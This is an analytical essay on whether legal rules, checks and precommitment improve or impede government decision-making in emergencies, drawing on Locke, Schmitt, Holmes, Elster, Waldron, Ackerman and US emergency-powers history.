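# Do Rules and Precommitment Improve or Impede Decisions in a Crisis?

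## What the dispute is about and what would count as evidence

Governments that face a war, an epidemic or a terrorist attack often claim powers they lack in ordinary times, such as the power to detain people without charge, bypass the legislature or keep their decisions from the courts. They usually justify this with the old maxim that necessity knows no law. On this view, a safe country can accept rules and outside review, but a country in danger needs speed and discretion. Lawyers and political theorists have argued about the maxim for centuries. Much of the argument is about liberty. A narrower part is about competence, or whether a government handles a crisis better or worse if it has bound itself beforehand. Binding oneself in this way is called precommitment. It means removing options one may be tempted to choose later, or making them harder to choose. A guest who hands over the car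 keys on arriving at a party has precommitted to not driving home drunk.

### The case from necessity

The moderate form of the maxim goes back to John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke gives the executive "prerogative", the power to act at its own discretion for the public good where the law is silent, "and sometimes even against it". He argues that legislatures are too large, and so too slow, for urgent matters, and that no lawmaker can foresee every accident. When a house is burning, he writes, the law should not stop anyone from pulling down an innocent neighbour's house to halt the fire. The people may limit prerogative by law when bad princes have used it for their own ends, and Locke thinks that the good or harm an action does them will "easily decide" whether the ruler was entitled to take it. But he holds that no judge on earth can settle a remaining disagreement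 between an executive and a legislature that depends on it for its meetings.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who sided with the Nazis after 1933, went much further. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens, in George Schwab's English translation, with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The exception is a danger so extreme that existing law does not cover it. Schmitt argues that nobody can list in advance what such a danger will look like or what ending it will take, so a constitution can at most name the person who acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* raises the objection that a law can set conditions for declaring an emergency and limit the means of fighting it. Schmitt replies that such attempts must fail because the future is unknown, but that does not seem to rule out every legal limit. The Roman republic, an example Schmitt himself discusses,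 gave its dictators extraordinary powers for a fixed time, and it could set that time limit without foreseeing the details of any emergency.

### Two liberal replies

Liberals, meaning people who want law to limit power, have given two answers that are easy to confuse. The older answer is that constraints prevent abuse. In a 2011 review for the online law journal Jotwell, the legal philosopher Martin Krygier traces it to the thirteenth-century English jurist Bracton, who described law as the bridle of power. Someone who gives this answer can admit that constraints slow a government down, and that a few plots may succeed that a secret police would have stopped, but still think the constraints are worthwhile.

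The other answer, the competence claim, is that constraints make emergency decisions more effective, quite apart from any abuse they prevent. Stephen Holmes's *In Case of Emergency* (2009) made the best-known modern case for it, starting from the rules that hospital staff follow when a patient's life is at stake. Holmes, a professor at New York University School of Law, was attacking the Bush administration's conduct after September 11, 2001, but his argument does not depend on rulers being wicked or stupid. In an earlier book that NYU Law Magazine quotes, he describes law as machinery for correcting the mistakes of even exceptionally talented officials. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule take the opposing side, holding that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive's policy decisions in an emergency.

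The competence claim is the only factual dispute between the two camps, and the two liberal answers need different evidence. A pilot's checklist may save the aircraft, though it does nothing to prevent tyranny. A ban on searching homes without a warrant may protect many innocent people from abuse but hinder the police by letting some guilty people escape. Proof that a government mistreated prisoners is therefore weak evidence about competence, unless the mistreatment also misled the government or wasted its resources. Even if the competence claim turned out to be false, the need to prevent abuse would still be a reason for constitutional government.

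Neither camp holds the extreme view its opponents sometimes attribute to it. Holmes accepts that some rules would get in the way if followed slavishly, and that responders facing an unprecedented threat should drop rules that stop them from acting well, but he objects to dropping rules wholesale. He also treats the central question as unsettled, writing that someone needs to establish whether oversight or a free hand adds more to the executive's capacity for effective action.

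### Rules, standards and checks

People in this debate use "rules" for several devices that work quite differently under pressure. In the strict sense, a rule attaches a fixed result to particular facts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses the example of a 65 mph speed limit, which a driver breaks by going faster even if the road is empty. A standard, such as "drive carefully", tells the decision-maker to weigh everything relevant.

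A presumption falls between the two. It is a rule that people follow unless they have good reason to think it does not fit the case, as when a family eats at seven unless someone has a good excuse. Holmes reads legal rights as presumptions. On his reading, a suspect's right to challenge the evidence requires the state to justify holding him but does not forbid it to hold him. If he is right, people who commonly complain that rights "tie the government's hands" misunderstand what kind of rule a right is. But much then depends on who judges whether the reason is good enough. If a president or government can set a presumption aside on its own authority, it comes close to having executive discretion, the freedom to act without rules or reviewers that can stop it.

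Another distinction concerns what the rule is about. A first-order rule says what to do: check the blood type twice, wash your hands. A second-order rule says how to decide: get a second opinion before major surgery. Holmes leans heavily on this difference. A legislature may be unable to say in advance which suspects a government should be free to hold without charge, but it can say in advance which steps officials must go through before holding anyone. That is also the gap in Schmitt's argument, since an unforeseeable danger rules out many first-order rules and far fewer second-order ones. (Readers who go on to Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, should know that he uses the term for something else. For Sunstein, people make a second-order decision when they choose a strategy for reducing the burden and the errors of later choices, and adopting a hand-washing rule would count as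 one.)

Many second-order rules work by adding a check, meaning someone who reviews the decision. Checks can be internal or external. In a restaurant, the head chef who tastes each dish before it leaves the kitchen is an internal check, because the chef and the cooks answer to the same owner, and the city's health inspector is an external one. In government, the executive's own lawyers are an internal check, while courts and legislatures are external. The difference matters in a crisis because whoever runs the organisation can usually overrule or replace an internal reviewer, or not tell them about the decision.

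### Urgent is not the same as new

Locke defends prerogative on the grounds that legislatures are slow and that lawmakers cannot foresee everything. The first reason concerns a crisis's urgency, or how little time there is to act, and the second concerns its novelty, or how little it resembles earlier crises. Holmes accuses defenders of executive discretion of blurring urgency and novelty, and the examples below show why that would matter.

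| | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes or hours to act | An airliner loses cabin pressure | Hijackers fly airliners into buildings on September 11, 2001 |
| Months or years to act | A river floods its valley most springs | Terrorists may one day obtain a nuclear weapon |

Holmes prescribes rehearsed first-order rules for urgent crises, because nobody has time to think, and second-order rules for long-lasting ones, because there is time to consult and the right answer is unclear. These prescriptions fit three of the four boxes fairly well. They fit the top right-hand box badly, because if a danger is both sudden and unlike anything before it, no drill matches it and there is no time for a second opinion. Holmes can still say that people freeze, fixate and panic in new emergencies much as they do in familiar ones, so rules aimed at those failings keep some of their value. Even so, the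 case for discretion is strongest in this box, and much of the dispute is about how many real decisions belong there.

Probably fewer crises are both urgent and new than the rhetoric of emergency implies. The fire in Locke's example is urgent but hardly new. Towns have burned before, so a town council can decide in advance who may order a house pulled down and who will compensate the owner. Crises also change over time. On the morning of September 11, officials had minutes to decide what to do about aircraft still in the air, but the government then had months, and later years, to decide how to treat its prisoners. It therefore makes more sense to classify individual decisions, rather than whole crises, by urgency and novelty. Holmes makes a similar distinction. He grants that speed and secrecy may be worth their drawbacks while officials carry out a policy, but doubts that they are while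 officials are still choosing one.

### Why the record is hard to read

The effects of a ruler's action seldom settle whether it was justified, although Locke expected them to. One reason is chance, which can ruin a careful decision or rescue a reckless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review procedure halves the risk of catastrophe in a crisis, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If twenty crises were handled with the procedure and twenty without it, there would still be a chance of nearly four in ten that the first group contained at least as many catastrophes as the second. No country has forty comparable emergencies to count, and most arguments about emergency powers rest on a handful. Holmes's political evidence comes mainly from one administration between 2001 and 2008. It shows that an executive with few checks can make grave mistakes, but not that a more closely checked one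 would have made fewer.

Secrecy also distorts the record, in more than one direction. An agency that foils a plot may keep quiet to protect its informants, so some successes of executive discretion never come to light. Agencies also hide failures, and Holmes thinks that official secrecy increasingly served that purpose after 2001. The successes of checks tend to leave little trace, because when a government lawyer talks a minister out of a foolish plan, historians have nothing to count. Counterterrorism policies are even harder to judge, since a year without an attack may mean that the policy worked or that nobody was planning one.

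Comparing crises handled by rules with crises handled by discretion also makes discretion look worse than it is, because governments are most likely to drop their rules when the danger is worst. If those crises go badly, the danger may be to blame. Similarly, patients rushed into emergency surgery die more often than patients who can wait, without the surgery being the cause. The character of the leaders can have the same effect. Careless leaders may both discard procedures and decide badly, and their failures would then be evidence only against giving discretion to careless people.

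Nobody can see what would have happened if a crisis had been handled differently. Holmes raises this problem against officials who plead necessity, comparing them to a man who says he killed an attacker in Central Park at three in the morning because he had no way to retreat. The man may be telling the truth, but no witness can confirm it, and people who have done wrong have every motive to plead necessity. An official who says a harsh measure was necessary has to show that no milder one would have worked, which is hard to prove. This is a good argument, but it also applies to the claim that a proper inquiry would have prevented some blunder. Nobody observed that outcome either, and hindsight makes such claims feel safer than they are.

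Measures against one danger usually leave another less guarded, so a fair judgement of whether one emergency decision was better than another has to count the neglected dangers as well as the one everybody was watching. Holmes gives the example of the CIA, which had few Arabic speakers, so each one it sent to Iraq was unavailable for other tasks.

In a hospital, researchers can avoid several of these difficulties by randomly choosing which wards use a checklist, so that the two groups differ in little else, but nobody can run such an experiment on wars. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from emergencies that are mostly familiar. For the cases closest to the political dispute, researchers can only reconstruct carefully what happened.

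### Four questions for a historical case

A bad outcome under a government that ignored its own rules is evidence for the competence claim only if the answers to four questions also favor that claim.

1. Was a procedure skipped? It should be a particular one that existed at the time, such as a legal review or a hearing, and not a general wish that officials had thought harder. If they followed every procedure and still failed, the case gives the claim no support.

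2. Would it plausibly have caught the error? The reviewers must have been able to reach the relevant facts at the time and had some reason to look for them. A court that would have seen only the executive's own mistaken evidence might well have approved the mistake.

3. Did a check operate and fail? Legislatures vote for bad wars and judges uphold bad detentions, and such cases count against the claim. Here its defenders face a temptation. Holmes says of the vote by which Congress authorised the Iraq war that the executive kept to the letter of the procedure and ignored its spirit. He may be right, but if every check that fails turns out not to have been a real check, no evidence could ever refute the claim. A reasonable test is whether the reviewers had the authority to stop the decision and a genuine opportunity to use it.

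4. What would its delay have cost? Reading a blood group aloud twice takes seconds. A legislative inquiry can take months, which may be ruinous in the middle of an attack and cheap before a war whose date the government is free to choose. The comparison has to be with the time that officials really had, since they may have claimed to have less.

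## Theory: how binding oneself in advance can add to one's power

Precommitment theory explains how a person or a government can sometimes gain from having fewer options, even though anyone with an extra option can decline to use it. The competence claim depends on this, because if extra options never hurt, a government could never gain by binding itself. Theorists have described at least three ways this can happen, and they don't all support the competence claim equally well.

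### Three ways to gain from a constraint

The best-known benefit of binding oneself in advance is protection against one's own later passion or haste. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster illustrates this in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) with a story from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens sing, but he knows that the song will make him swim to their island and die there. So he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to keep him there however much he begs. For Elster, an act counts as binding oneself only if it starts a process in the outside world, as tying Ulysses to the mast does, so merely resolving to be strong doesn't count. The story assumes that Ulysses thinks clearly when he gives the order and will not think clearly when he wants to revoke it. The philosopher János Kis calls this assumption "cognitive asymmetry" in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009).

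A cabinet might also gain from binding itself in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ministers know from experience that they approve nearly everything the police ask for in the days after a bombing, and later regret a third of it. They could adopt a rule that no such measure takes effect until they vote for it again a week later. The rule would prevent the harm from the measures they would have regretted, but it would also delay the sound ones by a week. The ministers gain only if the harm prevented is greater than the harm caused by the delay, so the same rule could be sensible for a detention law and disastrous for an order to close the airports.

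In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Holmes asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should bind people who never agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson thought it shouldn't, and that every constitution should lapse after nineteen years, his estimate of the life of a generation. Part of Holmes's answer is that some rules create abilities. A smoking ban restricts something people could do anyway, but without the rule that bishops move diagonally, there would be no such thing as moving a bishop in chess. He compares constitutions to grammar, which lets speakers say things they could not otherwise say. Similarly, a group cannot decide anything together until it has settled how to decide, and it will make little progress if it reopens that question at every meeting.

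Rules of succession add to a government's power by removing a choice in advance, and they matter most in emergencies. Lyndon Johnson took the oath of office about two hours after President Kennedy was shot in Dallas in November 1963. Because the rule kept Congress from choosing someone else, nobody had to negotiate over who was in charge, the generals knew whose orders to obey, and Johnson could act as president.

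In *Passions and Constraint* (1995), Holmes extends the argument to liberal government in general, claiming that limits on officials' arbitrary power can increase a state's capacity to solve problems and mobilise resources. Reason's review, *Locke Mess* (1996), points out that he finds an early version in Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French theorist better known as a defender of absolute monarchy. Bodin denied that a king could change the law of succession or give away the crown's lands, and on Holmes's reading such limits made the king stronger. Holmes also discusses "gag rules", by which a legislature keeps a divisive subject off its agenda so that it can get on with other business. For example, the US House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery from 1836 to 1844. This helped the House do other business but harmed enslaved people, so a rule can evidently make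 a government more capable without making it better.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a different kind of gain, which is that people with fewer options can be easier to believe. In one of his examples, a kidnapper has lost his nerve and would like to let his victim go, but fears that the victim will identify him to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to some disgraceful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper can ruin him if he talks. Schelling makes the same point about companies, whose legal privileges include the "right" to be sued. This helps them borrow, because few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue.

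A government that needs money quickly will struggle to borrow if lenders don't trust it to repay. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that English kings before 1688 had trouble borrowing because they could default whenever they liked, and that lenders began to trust the Crown once Parliament controlled its revenue. The Crown's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, during a war with France. Later historians have disputed how much of the change Parliament explains, but if North and Weingast are even partly right, limiting the king's discretion helped him borrow more for the war.

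Schelling's kind of precommitment can help a government prevent crises but make its response worse when one happens anyway. A vow never to pay ransoms can deter kidnappings, but if someone is kidnapped despite it, the government may have to let a hostage die whom money would have freed. Ulysses, by contrast, is still better off bound when he strains at the ropes. An argument from credibility may therefore justify binding a government before an emergency without showing that the government will decide any better during one. Showing that requires the Ulysses argument, Holmes's argument about enabling rules, or both.

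### From one sailor to a state

The comparison between Ulysses and a state long predates Elster. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he cites Spinoza, who observed that kings follow Ulysses's example when they tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. By then, Elster had lost much of his confidence in the comparison. He credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others, and he came to think this was often true of constitution-makers. A party that expects to lose the next election has good reason to write limits on the government into the constitution, even if it doesn't distrust its own passions.

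The competence claim could still hold, because a constraint could improve decisions whoever imposed it, just as a sailor is kept from drowning even if somebody else ties him to the mast. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, rejects the assumption, which she finds on both sides of the debate, that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. But Elster's point does remove one reason to expect constraints to improve decisions. Ulysses chose his ropes to fit a weakness he knew he had, whereas politicians who want to weaken their rivals choose whatever limits will hurt those rivals. It would be luck if the same limits led to good decisions in an epidemic.

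The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a further difficulty in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). He imagines a woman called Bridget who has long wavered between religious views. One day she settles on one, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. Months later she has new doubts and asks for the key. A friend who keeps a drunk man's car keys is protecting him, but Bridget is only thinking again, so it is hard to see what her friend would be protecting her from. Waldron believes that constitutional politics usually resembles Bridget's case, because people disagree in good faith about rights and the balance of opinion shifts. As Kis reports the argument, there is no justification for treating the majority that wrote the constitution as the community's true self and later majorities as fits of madness. Waldron adds that Ulysses's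 crew carried out an exact instruction, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles, so a community that binds itself through a court hands part of the decision to the judges.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to bind a government before an emergency. After an attack, some legislators will vote for wider detention powers because they are frightened, and others because they have learned something about the danger, and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Waldron allows that whole populations can panic, but he thinks that panics are brief and that a delaying procedure would deal with them without taking the decision away from the majority. But a compulsory delay is itself a precommitment, and a second-order rule. Defenders of executive discretion also say that a country in danger can't risk such a delay.

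Kis replies that Waldron's argument would also count against representative government, which Waldron regards as self-government. Elected representatives are also a small group who often disagree with most citizens and take no binding instructions from them. Kis then drops the assumption that somebody has to be irrational. He argues that a community has reason to entrench a procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to reach correct decisions, even when everyone is calm and well-meaning throughout. This is probably the best answer open to someone who holds the competence claim, but it turns a philosophical question into a factual one, because somebody has to show that the procedure leads to better decisions, including under pressure.

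Holmes could also reply that enabling rules don't depend on the Ulysses story. Johnson could take office within hours whether or not the people who wrote the succession rule feared their own passions, and however much Americans disagreed about him. Waldron does not count such rules as precommitment. He calls them "procedural pre-decision", because a community adopts them to settle how it will decide, not to rule out any particular decision. Holmes could stop calling them precommitment and his argument would still hold.

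This reply supports having some settled procedure but gives little reason to prefer one over another. "In an emergency the president decides everything" is also a settled procedure. Soldiers and officials would know whose orders to follow, and Schmitt would not have objected. To justify a role for courts and legislatures, Holmes needs evidence that their involvement improves decisions, which may be why he turned to hospitals in his 2009 lecture.

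### A precommitment designed for emergencies

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the Yale constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman, sets out the most detailed plan for binding a government before a crisis. Ackerman feared a cycle in which politicians respond to a terrorist attack with repressive laws, fail to stop the next attack, and then pass harsher laws. He did not think that insisting on every right at all times would break the cycle, because voters will not support a government that seems paralysed. His plan therefore gives the executive extraordinary powers immediately, above all the power to detain suspects without the usual evidence, but makes those powers harder and harder to keep.

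| Who must approve the emergency | For how long |
|---|---|
| The executive alone | One week at most if the legislature is sitting, two if it is not |
| A simple majority of the legislature | Two or three months |
| 60 per cent | Two months |
| 70 per cent | Two months |
| 80 per cent | Two months at a time, with no upper limit |

In a chamber of 100 members, 41 could end the emergency at the 60 per cent stage, and 21 could end it at the last stage. Ackerman expects the rising thresholds to change behaviour well before anyone loses a vote. Legislators can support the emergency at first, when opposing it would ruin them politically, and later oppose it, saying they have already backed it twice. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use his powers sparingly. He also has a reason to hide his mistakes, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority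 on the oversight committees, with immediate access to every document.

Ackerman considers simpler devices. In Rome the consul who appointed a dictator could not choose himself, and the dictator left office after six months, but Ackerman thinks it would be foolish to replace a Churchill just when a country needs him. Poland's constitution limits an emergency to ninety days and one extension of sixty. Ackerman objects that if the danger lasts longer, the government will be tempted to break the law. South Africa comes closest to his plan, requiring a simple majority at first and 60 per cent for later renewals. But the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats when he wrote, enough to renew an emergency without votes from any other party.

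Ackerman concedes that his plan has no chance as an amendment to the US Constitution, and offers much of it as a "framework statute", an ordinary law that sets out how Congress will make later decisions. Martha Minow of Harvard Law School, in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies* (2006), points out that a simple majority could then repeal the law when the 60 per cent vote fell due. She also doubts that fear fades as Ackerman assumes, because in 2006, more than four years after September 11, Congress renewed the wider powers of the USA PATRIOT Act and extended some of them. The House vote weakens that example, because the main renewal bill passed by 251 votes to 174, or 59 per cent, too few for any stage of Ackerman's scale after the first. Some members, though, might have voted differently under a higher threshold.

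Vermeule makes a different objection to the plan in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006). If politicians are as prone to exploit fear as Ackerman says, they will not enact a law that stops them from doing it. In *Inside or Outside the System?*, he and Posner find the same mistake in much legal scholarship, where writers blame a problem on officials' selfishness and then ask the same officials to solve it out of public spirit. The objection is fair, but it leaves out timing. Precommitment relies on people behaving differently at different times, and politicians who would exploit a panic might still vote for limits in a quiet year, when they don't know which party will hold power in the next crisis. The likelier obstacle is that nobody bothers in a quiet year. Minow compares emergency planning to making a will, which most Americans die without doing.

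Congress once bound the president in a quiet period. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let majorities in both houses end an emergency that the president had declared. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way without giving the president a chance to veto the decision. Since then, majorities in both houses have not been enough (Weitzman 2021), and Congress needs a supermajority to stop an emergency it disagrees with (Glass, *Partisan Emergencies*, 2025). In 2019, 59 senators and a majority of the House voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency went on. Present law lets 34 senators who side with the president keep an emergency alive, whereas Ackerman's plan would eventually allow 21 senators to end one.

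Other critics object to what the plan would permit. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), complain that Ackerman leaves the emergency powers vague. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books argues that officials could round up thousands of suspects without showing any court a factual basis, and that the plan would not stop them from claiming extraordinary powers under other laws. If so, a president who lost the 60 per cent vote could carry on much as before under those laws.

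### Foresight and a knot that holds

Ulysses had two advantages that governments often lack. The sorceress Circe had told him what the Sirens' song would do to him, and his crew had wax in their ears, so they could hear neither the song nor his orders to untie him. Precommitment can improve decisions only if the decision-maker has something like both advantages.

People who bind themselves in advance must foresee the kind of failure they want to prevent, but not the particular event. A legislature that does not know where terrorists will strike may still know that ministers panic, hide mistakes and hold on to powers they no longer need. But a legislature can also guard against the wrong failure. In the 1930s many members of Congress believed that arms sales and loans had dragged the United States into the First World War, and from 1935 they passed neutrality laws that banned arms sales to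 countries at war. When Germany invaded Poland in 1939, the ban kept American weapons from Britain and France. Many historians now think passivity was a greater danger than the recklessness Congress had guarded against.

Congress lifted that arms embargo by an ordinary vote within about two months of the invasion. The outcome was fortunate, but it illustrates the other condition, that those who bind themselves must be unable to undo the commitment at will. Thomas Hobbes thought no sovereign could meet it, since whoever can make laws can repeal them. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson, who quotes Hobbes in *Parchment and Politics* (2011), asks what a state could use to bind itself. Courts are the usual answer, but that leaves the question of why people who command soldiers obey judges. James Madison had the same worry, writing in 1788 that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government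 into suspending habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court review their detention, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure". AI companies' pledges to pause development raise a similar doubt when the company can rewrite its own pledge.

Levinson is less pessimistic than Hobbes. Following Madison, he suggests that a rule about who decides may hold better than a rule about what they must decide, provided it gives power to people whose interests lead them to defend the constraint. A faction that loses one vote under a procedure may expect to win others, so it has some reason to leave the procedure alone. The constraint doesn't have to be permanent, and Ackerman's complaint about Poland is that a government may break a constraint nobody can lawfully lift. But the people tempted to lift it must not be able to do so on their own. Ackerman's plan relies on the opposition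 parties to hold the government to the constraint, because they gain little from prolonging its extraordinary powers. In the weeks after an attack, however, their members and voters may be as frightened as everyone else, and so subject to the same temptation.

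## The argument from the emergency room

A procedure helps in a crisis only if frightened people can still follow it. Hospital staff manage this every day, and Holmes built *In Case of Emergency* around an example he saw himself. His daughter, who has since recovered, was in a coma after a serious fall when two nurses hurried in to prepare a blood transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag, and the other read the patient's name and blood type from her chart. Then they swapped the bag and chart and did it again.

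The nurses knew that delay could kill a patient, but they spent time on the script because the wrong blood could too. Holmes uses them to answer a common charge of the Bush years, that anyone who wanted to keep habeas corpus or the Geneva Conventions in the fight against al-Qaeda must be underestimating the danger. The nurses followed their rules because they took the danger seriously, and one counterexample is enough to answer the charge. But we can't tell from the story whether a government should be run like a hospital ward, or how many deaths the double reading prevents, which trials would have to measure.

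### Why urgency favours rules

Holmes points out that in an emergency room the lack of time is the main reason for having rules, whereas defenders of executive discretion usually base their case on urgency. Following a rule takes less thought than working out what to do, because somebody worked that out earlier, when there was more time. Rules also let people coordinate without discussion. If a patient stops breathing, a team with a protocol knows who does what, while four people using their own judgement may all reach for the same piece of equipment.

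Teams can practise a rule in advance, which they can't do with discretion. Firefighters rehearse getting an unconscious colleague out of a third-storey window until they hardly have to think about it. Recruits learn the routine from older hands, so in a crisis their superiors can attend to larger problems instead of instructing them. Holmes thinks the same is true in war, where a field commander who told his troops that no rules applied to prisoners would soon lose control of his army.

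People also make predictable mistakes under stress. They freeze or panic, or they fixate on one danger and miss another. Once they have chosen a course, they hate to admit that it was wrong. The nurses' script deals with some of this by making the second reading compulsory, so the nurses can catch a misread label without one having to suspect herself or the other having to accuse her.

Holmes denies that such rules prevent improvisation. Nurses who follow the transfusion script can still devise a new treatment for an unusual injury, and they may do it more calmly because the routine tasks need little attention. In his view, whether fewer options are better depends on what people would do with the extra ones. An exhausted nurse who is free to skip washing her hands will sometimes skip it.

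### What stays the same in a new emergency

One reply is that emergency-room staff see the same problems over and over, and that a blood check has one right answer. Terrorism after 2001 was different. Al-Qaeda's members fit neither the rules for criminals, because they plotted mass murder from abroad for political ends, nor the rules for soldiers, because they had no state that could surrender or sign a treaty.

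Holmes answers that people make the same kinds of mistakes even when the danger is new. Officials facing a plot that nobody imagined will still fixate on one threat and defend their errors. This is probably the most important step in his argument, and a good one, but it preserves only some of the benefits he lists. A team can't rehearse for a danger nobody has described, and a protocol for dividing up tasks is little use if nobody knows what the tasks are. Rules can still protect against human error, but much of that protection has to come from second-order rules, such as a duty to hear someone who disagrees.

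Holmes holds that urgent dangers call for drills and lasting ones for consultation, which leaves his opponents little room, even in the case of nuclear terrorism. He expects that threat to endure for decades, so officials have time to consult. If a bomb went off in an American city, he adds, that would be like an enormous house fire, and rescuers would need drills. His scheme still leaves a gap for dangers that are both sudden and new. Holmes partly allows for them when he says that some emergencies are best managed by a combination of rules and discretion, but he does not say what the combination should be.

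### From the ward to the constitution

Krygier's review in Jotwell puts the analogy with emergency medicine at the centre of Holmes's argument and calls it hard to resist. It is easier to resist when Holmes extends it to courts and legislatures. Both nurses work for the same hospital, so their cross-check is internal. A president could copy it by having two government lawyers read every order aloud, without involving Congress or a judge. A second opinion before surgery may come from outside the hospital, but the patient can disregard it, whereas a court can order the government to release a prisoner. In a short newspaper version of the argument, *Rules for Calamity and Crisis* in Daily News Egypt, Holmes recommends "obligatory consultation" with independent and informed people. The medical examples support that much, but they do not obviously support giving anyone a veto.

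Holmes also describes the rules of due process as time-tested. That is a fair description of the rules for ordinary criminal trials, because courts have held so many, although they seldom learn for certain who was guilty. Countries fight far fewer wars, so rules about who may start a war have been tested less. Such a rule can last two centuries because it works, because people revere it, or because it is hard to amend.

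One of Holmes's footnotes describes a case that is awkward for his argument. Infections fell after intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short hygiene checklist. A federal office that protects the subjects of medical research then blocked the checklist because patients and staff had not given informed consent, though it relented in early 2008. Holmes cites the episode to show that a badly conceived rule can get in the way of a good one. But the good rule was a drill for the hospitals' own staff, and an outside reviewer blocked it by insisting on a procedure. Holmes wants outside reviewers to be able to insist on procedures in national security too, so he needs a reason to expect them to do better there.

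He uses the hospital analogy to counter his opponents' metaphors, such as "tying hands" and "taking off the gloves", and to offer a clue to people who design counterterrorism policy, not to supply a reason for outside checks. His case for those checks rests on several further arguments, most of which don't depend on the analogy.

### Security against security

Richard Posner, a federal judge and the father of Eric Posner, pictured emergency policy as a pair of scales with individual rights in one pan and public safety in the other. Holmes grants that liberty and security do sometimes conflict. What he dislikes about the picture is that it makes every loss of liberty look like a gain in safety. Officials mostly have to choose between one danger and another, he argues, and he gives a long list of examples:

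- Police who arrest a gang of plotters early may expose their own informant, and police who wait may be too late.
- Locking up angry young men keeps them off the streets, but in prison some of them may turn from cranks into killers.
- Refusing visas to students from Saudi Arabia might keep out an attacker, but it costs the United States friendships with talented people there.
- If the FBI has to chase every flimsy tip, it has fewer agents for the promising ones.

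In 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney argued that the risks of inaction were far greater than the risk of action. Holmes replies that when staff and money are limited, acting on one threat means neglecting another. So a small chance of catastrophe can't justify an enormous effort to prevent it until somebody has asked which other catastrophes are just as likely.

Holmes's examples are hard to dispute, and they show that officials should think carefully when choices are close. But someone could accept every example and still want the president to weigh the choices alone, because the president has the best information. Holmes says that Posner and Vermeule make a logical mistake here. Even if the executive alone decides better than a court alone, the two together might decide better still. He is right about the logic, but a reviewer takes time and can replace a sound decision with a poor one, so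 the two together might also decide worse. To show that review helps, Holmes has to identify errors that the executive tends to make and that outsiders are well placed to catch.

His argument is weaker when he discusses motives. He suspects that talk of liberty and security suited politicians because it hid their gambles with security from voters. If a measure outraged civil libertarians, the public might take the outrage as proof that the government was doing everything it could. He also suggests that officials turned to harsh interrogation partly out of a desire for revenge, but admits that nobody can prove or disprove such speculations. The competence claim doesn't depend on them, because a badly informed decision is just as harmful when the person who made it meant well.

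### Errors that outsiders might catch

Holmes thinks some secrecy is indisputably vital to national security, but he asks who should decide how much. He argues that secret agents overrate their secrets because having them makes the agents feel important, and that officials who have blundered have an obvious reason to classify the blunder. Officials also keep secrets from one another. According to Holmes, a small group in the Defense Department and the vice president's office hid major decisions from the State Department until it was too late to reverse them, so experts who might have noticed a mistake never had the chance.

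Holmes, crediting his colleague David Golove, notes that congressional oversight has sometimes helped experts in separate agencies find out what the others know. He concedes that it takes up officials' time and that nobody thinks Congress organises it well. A president could also address the problem within the executive branch by ordering the agencies to talk to each other. Holmes would presumably answer that a president who wants to avoid dissent won't give the order.

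His argument about rules of evidence is stronger, because he identifies a particular error and explains who would cause it. If a government will detain people on weak evidence, anyone with a grudge has more reason to lie about an enemy, and so does an informer who wants a lighter sentence. An honest person who has seen something odd next door may keep quiet for fear of sending an innocent neighbour to prison for years. In Afghanistan and Pakistan, the United States paid bounties for captured "terrorists", which gave the sellers a reason to hand over anyone they could catch. Cross-examination and limits on hearsay make such lies harder to pass off, so they protect officials as well as the accused. The argument applies to new dangers as well as old ones, since people with grudges will exploit a credulous government whatever it fears.

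Strict rules could make a government more effective, but with a drawback, as a hypothetical example shows. Under loose rules, the government would hold 100 suspects, including 15 terrorists. Under strict rules, it would hold 12 suspects, including 10 terrorists. Its interrogators have time to question 20 people properly. Under the strict rules they can question every suspect, including all 10 terrorists. Under the loose rules they don't know whom to choose, so they can expect to question about 3 terrorists. The strict rules yield far more information, but they also leave 5 terrorists at large whom the loose rules would have locked up.

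A defender of discretion will care most about those five, especially if one of them might get a nuclear weapon. Holmes replies that people who reason this way overlook how wrongful detentions harm security, by making new enemies and by driving away relatives and neighbours who might have reported a real plot. Both sides are making factual claims that a comparison with a hospital cannot settle. The answer also depends on timing, because cross-examination can help a government decide whether to hold someone for another year, but not an official who must decide within the hour whether a tip about an attack is genuine.

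Holmes's broadest argument assumes that everyone makes mistakes, nobody likes admitting them, and everyone enjoys exposing a rival's. On his reading, the US Constitution uses these tendencies by giving one branch the power to make mistakes and giving the power to correct them to the other two branches, as well as to the public and the press. This can work even if judges know no more about terrorism than the CIA does, since it may be enough that they have no stake in defending the CIA's mistakes.

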